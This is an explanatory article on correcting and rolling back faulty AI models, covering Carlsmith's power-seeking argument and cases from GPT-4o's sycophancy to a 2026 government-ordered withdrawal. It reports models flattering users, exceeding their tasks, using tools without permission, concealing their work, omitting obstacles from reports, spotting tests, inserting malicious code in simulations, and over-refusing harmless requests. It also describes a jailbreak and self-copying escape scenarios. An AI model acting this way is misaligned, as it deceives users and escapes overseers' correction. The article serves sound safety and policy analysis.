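# Rolling back a misbehaving AI model: central serving, open weights and acting agents

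## What is a model rollback, and which argument about AI risk relies on it?

A model rollback is the replacement of an AI model in use with an earlier version, usually because the newer version has misbehaved. Software companies have long done the same with faulty updates to websites and apps. Whether a company can do it with an AI model depends on who holds the copies, as two releases by OpenAI show. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their impulses. Three days after completing the update, OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In August 2025 it published a different model, gpt-oss-120b, as a file that anyone could download. OpenAI warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)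 that attackers could alter such a model and that the company would then be unable "to revoke access". Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and note that OpenAI could reverse only the first release.

### Weights, serving and agents

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the model on a great deal of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. A single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can run it. Anyone with the file can copy it, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

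Serving a model means running it on computers so that users can send it requests. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the text travels to a data centre, where a machine runs the model on it and sends back only the answer, so the user never holds the weights. A model is centrally served if every copy in use runs on machines that the developer controls. Most closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, are centrally served, though a developer may also let partners run copies on their own machines. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run, change and pass on. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of an intermediate case, because customers can adapt it to their own needs through OpenAI's service without receiving the weights.

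Adapting a model in this way is called fine-tuning, which is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour. OpenAI says it takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The GPT-4o update was a new set of weights produced by this kind of process, so OpenAI rolled it back by loading the old set, which it still had. Outsiders can also fine-tune an open-weight model, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. According to Casper and colleagues, there are thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Each of these is a new file with its own copies.

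A plain chatbot only returns text. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal with little human oversight. The software that gives the model tools and memory and keeps it running is called a harness. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that outside programmers define, and it published simple harnesses along with them. When the model requests a web page, for example, the harness fetches the page, adds it to the model's input and runs the model again. This process repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. The harness is separate from the model's weights, so an operator can put a different model into the same harness. The results of what an agent has already done, such as sent emails, deleted files and payments, are outside both the harness and the weights.

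### What a rollback does and leaves undone

Correction, in the broad sense, is any step after a failure that stops it, replaces the faulty model or repairs the effects. These three tasks are easy to confuse because in the best-known cases one company did the first two at the same time.

Stopping the model means cutting off access or halting the process that runs it. If the developer ends access without substituting an earlier version, this is called a withdrawal. Replacing the copies is harder, because the better version has to reach every place where the faulty one runs. If other people hold the copies, the developer needs a recall, as a carmaker does with a bad brake part, though a carmaker can at least look up many of the owners. Repair deals with the effects the model has already had. Sometimes a compensating action is enough, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it, as a refund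 does for a mistaken purchase. Some actions, such as leaking a secret, are irreversible.

A rollback performs the second task. When the developer serves every copy, it also performs the first, because all requests go to the old weights and nobody is running the new ones. It does not accomplish the third. Restoring the old version of GPT-4o on Tuesday did not undo anything a person had done on the new version's encouragement over the last weekend of April 2025.

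With open weights, the developer can stop only the copies on its own machines. Sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face, can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misuse. But they write that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", and that a developer who publishes a corrected version cannot make anyone adopt it. Agents add to the third task no matter who holds the weights, because an agent's mistakes take effect in the world as it works.

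### Carlsmith's fifth premise

These practical matters bear on the larger question of whether humanity could permanently lose control of advanced AI. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the standard analyses, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. It divides the worry into six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The short labels below come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). Thorstad criticises the argument but treats Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation of it.

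1. Possibility: it becomes feasible to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that model accurately what power over people would gain them (65%).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40%).
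4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking scales until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that outcome drastically and lastingly reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

Multiplied together, the figures give about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

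The third and fourth premises rest on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable planner with a faulty goal has a reason to acquire it. Thorstad disputes this step. Money would help most people with most of their aims, but few of them rob banks. The fifth premise concerns whether people manage to stop the systems that do seek power. Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the disempowerment of everyone. For the harm to grow from one to the other, correction would have to fail. Carlsmith uses "correction" more narrowly than above, for cases in which people notice that a system is seeking power and prevent it from getting or keeping any.

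Carlsmith's example of an easy correction is a laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. This is easy because the laboratory holds every copy of the system. The hard example is a system that has broken into an unknown number of computers and copied itself onto them. People might understand exactly what was wrong with that system and still be unable to replace the copies, because they could not find them.

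Carlsmith expects easy cases to come first, because weaker systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where they will get caught. Early, contained episodes of power-seeking are "warning shots", and Carlsmith would rather they happen while there is time to learn from them. But there are three reasons not to rely on them. First, recognising a problem does not solve it, and some fixes only hide it. For example, a developer who penalises a model for lying may end up with a model that avoids only the lies that would be detected. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting what people will detect, so warning shots may become rarer even if the problem remains, giving the false impression that it has been solved. Third, some developers may continue despite knowing the danger, for profit or out of fear of falling behind. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where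 emissions continued after scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s.

Carlsmith still thinks that the response to a frightening incident "could well be enough to avert catastrophe". Such an incident could set off recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. These responses are most likely to fail if capabilities rise very quickly, if safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones, or if misaligned systems behave well for a long time after release. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that even when little time separates the first warning from the dangerous system, some decisions can be quick, "for example, to recall a product". But this assumes that somebody can recall the product, which may not be true of a model with open weights.

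### The argument from corrected failures

Carlsmith wrote before ChatGPT existed. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have used language models, developers have dealt with real failures, and this experience has led to an argument against the fifth premise. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows. Deployed models have misbehaved many times since 2023. In the known cases, users or developers noticed, and the developer changed, paused or replaced the model, sometimes within days. Capabilities rise step by step, so the next failure will probably resemble the last one on a somewhat larger scale, and the people who face it will have tests and monitoring built in response to earlier failures. If a system began to accumulate power, developers would therefore correct it while it was still weak enough to correct.

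Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who made part of this argument in 2020 when he said that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. OpenAI has adopted a similar idea as company policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that when progress is continuous, developers make each new system safe by studying how the current one behaves in use. The company restated the case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* in July 2026, after limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that its tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests and safeguards based on what it had observed, and then restored limited access. A 2025 plan on the alignment science blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies the same method before release.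 Under the plan, developers look for signs of misalignment, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, try again, and keep monitoring the model after release.

Others give reasons why the pattern should hold. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations do not hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They say a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would face "immediate shutdown and redesign", so it would never be trusted with anything critical. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak sees little sign so far of models scheming or colluding, which means developers can use models to monitor other models. He adds that alignment is improving,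 but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes.

On Carlsmith's figures, halving the probability of the fifth premise to 20% would halve the total, to about 2.6%. The record of past corrections also bears on the fourth premise, which Carlsmith doubts partly because he expects people to respond to warning shots. Halving both probabilities would lower the total to about 1.3%. Whether anyone should make such large reductions depends on how well past corrections predict future ones.

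The well-known fixes may not be a good guide to other cases, because two circumstances helped them. First, the developer served every copy, so one decision reached every user. Otherwise, noticing a failure no longer leads to a fix that reaches everyone. Second, the harm largely ended when the model stopped, since a chatbot that is no longer running gives no more bad advice. If a model causes lasting harm, a fix comes after the damage has been done. OpenAI says testing before release must go together with other measures, including "the ability to pause or roll back when needed". In its 2025 statement, OpenAI also foresaw AI systems running on personal devices and in networks of agents, beyond centralised infrastructure. It wrote that people must still be able to deactivate these systems, and presented this as something to design.

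Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an ability that a developer can withdraw from a closed model this year may well exist next year in an open-weight model, from which nobody can withdraw it. Because of this delay, people can learn from failures in closed models, some months ahead, what open models of the same strength are likely to do.

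In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but rejects the further claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. On that view, people may learn a good deal from the failures they correct, but it remains open whether a correction would work when it was really needed.

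Narayanan and Kapoor's answer does not rely on rollback. They argue that the main defences against misaligned AI lie downstream of the model, in better cybersecurity, hardened infrastructure and the ordinary controls on money and other consequential decisions, and that these work no matter who holds the weights. They may be right, but the fifth premise would then depend on how well those defences work against capable agents. The record contains little evidence about that, because it consists largely of companies pausing and replacing their own models.

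## How does a company correct a model when it serves every copy?

A company that runs every copy of its model can correct it much as it would repair a faulty website. Somebody notices a problem, and somebody with authority decides to act. Engineers then apply a quick patch to limit the harm, move users back to a version that worked, and check that the problem has gone. When OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update, this took about five days from when the first users received the faulty version.

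### From the first complaint to the restored version

To catch problems after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, recommend testing the model repeatedly, automatically monitoring what users send and receive, and following reports from outside researchers, user complaints and the news. Their plan borrows heavily from cybersecurity, where many alerts turn out to be false and an analyst has to sort them. They suggest giving this work to a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock and whose director can call an emergency meeting.

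Deciding whether to roll back a model may be harder than carrying out the rollback, because early evidence of a fault is often ambiguous and restoring an older version also removes the new one's improvements. A patch that engineers can quickly apply and withdraw therefore helps.

One such patch is a change to the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. The model processes these instructions together with the user's message each time it answers, so if engineers add an instruction not to flatter people, it affects the next answer without further training. Another patch is a filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Neither patch changes the weights, so the model keeps the tendency that caused the trouble but shows it less often.

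For a full rollback, engineers switch users' requests to an older set of weights. A routing program in the data centre sends each request to one of many machines that have a model loaded. Engineers typically load the stored older version onto some of these machines and send them a small share of the traffic. If the answers arrive on time and look normal, the engineers raise the share until the faulty version receives no requests. OpenAI took about a day to do this with GPT-4o, in order, it said, to "manage stability and avoid introducing new issues".

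All requests pass through the company's routing, so one change there reaches everyone. Users do not have to install anything, and they cannot keep the faulty version even if they prefer it. By contrast, an update to ordinary software on a user's own computer may wait months until the user accepts it.

Afterwards, the company checks that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. An old version has an advantage here over a newly trained fix, because the company already knows how the old version behaves with the public. The fix may have faults of its own.

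### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explained the GPT-4o case in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published once the rollback was complete, briefly explains that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in shaping the model's personality. The longer post of 2 May 2025 describes the training and the tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who had found the first post thin, compared the second to the report engineers write after an outage.

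In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff typically test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too much.

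The sycophancy came from how OpenAI scores the model's answers during training. The score combines several weighted signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

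This can happen without anybody intending it. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins if only the main signal counts, but if the two signals count equally, it averages 0.6 and the flattering answer averages 0.75, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

Before release, the update went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. But the A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the update had just trained the model on thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to please people in the moment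 will probably do well on those measures.

The best warning came from the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking to each new model, a practice it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the new version felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests it required before release checked for it. Managers chose to follow the favourable numbers despite the staff's vague unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

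The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says quickly reduced much of the harm. They began the full rollback on Monday 28 April and finished it the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a problem that lasted less than a week could still affect a very large number of conversations. Neither post mentions an attempt to contact people who had received bad advice.

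OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It had used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mainly to track progress, while the tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. The company now committed to treating deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was subjective and the A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to its expert testers, and planned an optional phase in which volunteers could try some models early. It also promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to seem subtle.

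These changes were sensible, and most of them concern detecting the problem. Once OpenAI knew about the problem, it needed only hours to reduce it and about two days to remove it. The delay arose because the tests missed the fault and OpenAI overruled the people who had partly noticed it.

### Limits, restrictions and shutdown

Restoring an older version is only one possible response. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe five groups of measures that a company can combine, from limits on particular users to complete shutdown. Their plan covers only models that the developer controls access to. They consider such restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models.

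The narrowest measures restrict access for particular users. A company can block individuals or groups, or cut off everyone except an approved list. To do so, it has to know who its users are, which is fairly easy with paying customers but hard with people who reach the model through another company's app. The developer may therefore need identity checks and data-sharing agreements with those companies. It should also draw up the approved list before an emergency, so that it doesn't have to work out in a hurry which customers provide essential services.

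A company can slow a problem, though not end it, by limiting the number of prompts, users or applications built on the model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes it practical to run agents on its model. Journalists then discover that an opposition group is using such agents to destabilise the government of a small country. The company restores the old limit for all but its critical customers and keeps it for several months while it identifies the culprits. It can move quickly because it already has a written procedure for dangerous new uses of the model.

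Other measures reduce what the model can do. The developer can limit how much text the model takes into account, restart conversations after a few exchanges, filter dangerous answers or stop customers from fine-tuning the model. It can also stop an agent from setting itself new tasks. Filters need the most careful preparation because they have to act without waiting for a person. For example, a filter must block instructions for making a new pathogen before the user receives them.

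A company may instead restrict what people use the model for. It can ban high-stakes applications, offer narrower versions for particular jobs or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser. To enforce a ban, the company needs terms of use that let it penalise customers who break them, and enough information about customers to detect violations.

Shutdown can mean withdrawing the model from the market, switching off the machines that run it, destroying the weights and related data, or forbidding a new release until independent reviewers approve it. It needs the most preparation, because customers may have built their own services on the model, and in some industries an interruption could itself cause deaths. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to agree beforehand on a substitute, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and to state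 in the contract that the developer may interrupt the service. Their plan uses rollback largely to give customers an earlier model while the newer one is unavailable.

A company must also decide who may take these steps. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic responses when a danger is well defined and moves too fast for people, and human judgement for unforeseen dangers. They leave open how widely to share the authority, but they point to Toyota's production lines, where any worker could pull a cord to halt production. Amazon adopted the idea for customer service, where support staff can pull a product from sale after reports of defects. An AI company could give its testers similar power. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update but did not have the authority to decide whether to release it.

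### Bing, Gemini and Grok

In three other well-known cases, the company responded without returning to older weights. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited public in February 2023. It did not limit the length of conversations, and in long ones the chatbot sometimes became strange or rude. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* attributed this to very long sessions, which could "confuse the underlying chat model". The company capped conversations at five turns, each a question and a reply, and allowed 50 turns a day. It said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

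The cap was crude, but Microsoft could loosen it gradually. It soon allowed six turns per session and 60 a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Later it raised the limits from 10 turns per session and 120 a day to 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Microsoft could have stopped at any step if the strange answers had come back. O'Brien and colleagues cite a remark by Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that preparation had been key to cutting red tape during the repair.

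Writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explains that the image generator launched in the Gemini app three weeks earlier had produced some inaccurate or even offensive images of people. Google had tuned the system to show a wide range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" (quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*). The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google switched off images of people on 22 February 2024 and took the feature back for internal testing.

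The Grok case of July 2025 had a different cause. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. After it posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, xAI apologised and said the fault was in an update to the code that fed the bot its input, not in the language model itself. For about 16 hours, outdated instructions in that code had led the bot to echo X users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI disabled the bot's replies, removed the code and reworked the system around it. Loading older weights would not have helped, because the same code would have fed the older model the same material. Before a company rolls anything back, it has to find out whether the fault is in the weights, the system prompt or the surrounding software.

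| Case | Time to notice | Time to act | Lever | What remained unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat, February 2023 (Microsoft) | About a week after the preview opened | About ten days after the preview opened | Cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day | The model's behaviour in long conversations, which users could no longer have |
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 (Raghavan) | No date given; users complained within three weeks of launch | About three weeks after launch | Pause of one feature | The image generator itself, and pictures that people had already shared |
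| Grok on X, July 2025 (xAI) | The morning after the update | About 16 hours after the update | Bot's replies disabled, faulty code removed | Posts that people had already read and copied |

The fixes differed in how much of the underlying weakness they left in place. xAI removed what it had identified as the cause. Microsoft and Google first prevented the situation in which the fault appeared, and then had to improve the system itself, which was slower. Google warned that its image generator might still produce inaccurate results, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

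### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

In September 2026 OpenAI caught a faulty model earlier, before its release. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a version of GPT-6 Astra that could do more without human help, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not do so, because the model had fallen short of its safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

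Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, which Gangwar (2026) summarises in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions closely enough. It used outside tools and services and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking anyone. It was also more deceptive, concealing what it had and had not done.

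In a statement quoted in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026), Jain described the difficulty as finding the line between "staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". Training an agent to persist through obstacles can make it more likely to get past a restriction that somebody put there on purpose, while training it to respect restrictions can make it give up too easily to be useful.

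In April 2025, OpenAI's tests for deception did not normally hold up a release, and the company put favourable numbers ahead of its testers' judgement. Seventeen months later, it gave deception as one of its reasons for cancelling a major product. No ChatGPT user had to notice the fault, and there was no public version to roll back. The tests could find this sort of fault because OpenAI was looking for it, whereas it had not been looking for sycophancy in April 2025.

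A company can cancel a release and still keep the model, however. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6. The base model is the model before fine-tuning, so OpenAI kept the expensive part and planned to work on the behaviour. This makes sense if the fault comes from the fine-tuning, but nobody outside the company can easily check this.

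The next version came seven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports on safety tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model called Sol. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault, but this time it was satisfied enough to release the model. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews the findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks the steady scores are a bad sign because the tests are likely to become more misleading as models improve.

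Jackson credits OpenAI for the cancellation but objects that a private company made the decision alone. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and competitors had a strong incentive to exploit the delay. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. With a regulator, cautious decisions could depend less on one company's goodwill. The regulator would still have to find the fault, though, and in this case the public evidence came from OpenAI's own tests.

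### What the successful corrections had in common

The flattery, rudeness, wrong pictures and antisemitic posts all appeared on a screen, where anyone could recognise them and pass them on. With so many people using ChatGPT, somebody was bound to complain within days. Few users would have complained about a false report from GPT-6.1 Astra, because a person who relies on an agent's report may have no other way of knowing what the agent did. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a deceptive model could recognise a test and behave well until nobody is watching. This worry is no longer purely theoretical, because in OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested.

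The companies also wanted to act, and acting was fairly easy. Each fault was embarrassing, and correcting it meant that users lost a personality that was a few days old, one feature or some long conversations. O'Brien and colleagues mention two older withdrawals that were just as easy. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for posting toxic messages, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will hesitate more when a shutdown would break their customers' products and send those customers to a competitor. OpenAI accepted part of this commercial cost with GPT-6.1 Astra, but no customer had yet built anything on that model.

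In each case the company that made the decision also controlled the service. A company can do this without having trained the model. Microsoft could limit Bing's chatbot, which ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, because people reached it through Microsoft's service. A developer that has given the weights to a partner also needs that partner's cooperation, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to arrange this before an incident.

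Finally, OpenAI had a good version of GPT-4o to return to. Microsoft and Google had no such version, because Bing's chatbot was a new product and Gemini's image generator had existed for only three weeks. Their practical choice was to restrict the feature or switch it off. An older version may also be less safe than its owner would like. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which the company had released earlier that month. On the same day, Jackson reports, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. In these simulations it invented false identities to deceive software developers and inserted malicious code into their projects, though it often appeared to be aware that the setting was simulated. O'Brien and colleagues write that if it is unclear whether the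 previous model is free of the fault, the company may have to withdraw that one too, along with others before it.

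## When does central serving fail to deliver a correction?

In the cases so far, each company corrected its own model by choice, and its users lost little. In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw a model three days after its worldwide release. The company obeyed within hours, but it could do so only by cutting off every user.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked many requests about hacking and some about biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme whose members use Anthropic's models to find and repair weaknesses in software.

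At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the order was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

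Officials did not explain their concern in detail. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The model had not pursued any aim of its own, so this was a response to possible misuse rather than misalignment, though the same switch would work for either.

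The order concerned nationality, which an online service has little reason to know. An email address and a payment card do not show whether an engineer in Chicago is American or French. Many requests also come from customers' software, with no person logging in. Greenberg Traurig warned that a customer's foreign employees might reach the models indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone the same day. An approved list of the kind O'Brien and colleagues recommend would have helped only if it recorded each user's citizenship.

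The order arrived with less than seven hours of that Friday left. OpenAI had needed about a day to restore the older GPT-4o. Anthropic did not have to restore an older model, because Claude Opus 4.8 and others were already running and stayed available. Switching a model off can therefore be even faster than rolling it back.

Anthropic obeyed but objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be far more serious, and no tester had found one in Fable 5. Anthropic thinks that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that a standard under which one narrow jailbreak justified a recall "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments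 should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

In later tests by Anthropic, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. But outsiders also doubted the danger, and about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter urging the government to reverse the ban, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. If they were right, customers lost the models for nearly three weeks because of a false alarm.

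On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon after. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a news analysis from DeepLearning.AI, reports that users complained about restricted coding tasks and refusals of basic biology questions.

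Carlsmith feared that some developers would continue despite a known danger. In this case, one letter from a government stopped a developer that wanted to continue. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on correction, but the government had this power because Anthropic is an American company that obeyed the law and could still reach the copies.

### GLM-5.2, one day later

On 13 June the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service. Three days later it published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share them. The model has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). It scored 51 on a widely used index of model ability, while the next-best open-weight models scored 44. By 17 June, nine companies were serving it through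 a single marketplace, nearly all at less than a third of the price of Claude Opus.

Z.ai cannot have built such a model in a day, so the timing was partly luck. The company cited the ban as evidence that customers cannot rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%, The Next Web reports.

How well GLM-5.2 could replace Fable 5 depended on the task. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, also from DeepLearning.AI, gives Elo ratings for producing business documents such as spreadsheets and memos: 1,587 for Fable 5, 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that is *d* points behind should win 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of direct comparisons, so GLM-5.2 would beat Fable 5 about 14% of the time and Opus 4.8 about 37% of the time. For office work, most of Anthropic's customers therefore did better to stay with the older Opus 4.8. At finding software bugs, however,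 GLM-5.2 matched Mythos, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Asokan (2026) summarises in *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos*.

That was the sort of ability the US government had been worried about. When users can switch to another model, a withdrawal aimed at misuse loses more of its effect than one aimed at misalignment. Withdrawing a model because of what people can do with it achieves little if they can soon do the same with another. But if Fable 5 had been deceiving its users, those who moved to GLM-5.2 would have escaped that fault, though they might have met others.

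### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users can also obstruct the removal of a model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours thousands of people were protesting, many using the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user in a creative business called the sudden loss a "huge blow". Others objected mainly that OpenAI had given them no choice. The posts illustrate why some people objected, but they can't be used to estimate how many did, because they came from only 381 accounts,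 all using a protest hashtag.

OpenAI gave way in less than a week. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted the company had not realised how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, and that paying users got the model back. Over the following months, OpenAI made its newer models warmer and easier to customise. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, citing these improvements and the fact that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026).

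That could still mean about 100,000 people, according to an estimate in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They protested again, and this time OpenAI went ahead. But it kept GPT-4o available to programmers through its API, which lets other software use the model, and some users tried to build their own replacements using the API.

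Resistance thus delayed the removal by about six months. OpenAI had presented the change as an improvement rather than a safety measure, so it might have gone ahead despite the resistance if it had believed GPT-4o was dangerous. But people had become attached to a model with a known tendency to flatter. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of several GPT models, cites a researcher who treats such attachment as a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. A likeable model can have this effect without planning it, and training on users' approval encourages models to be likeable.

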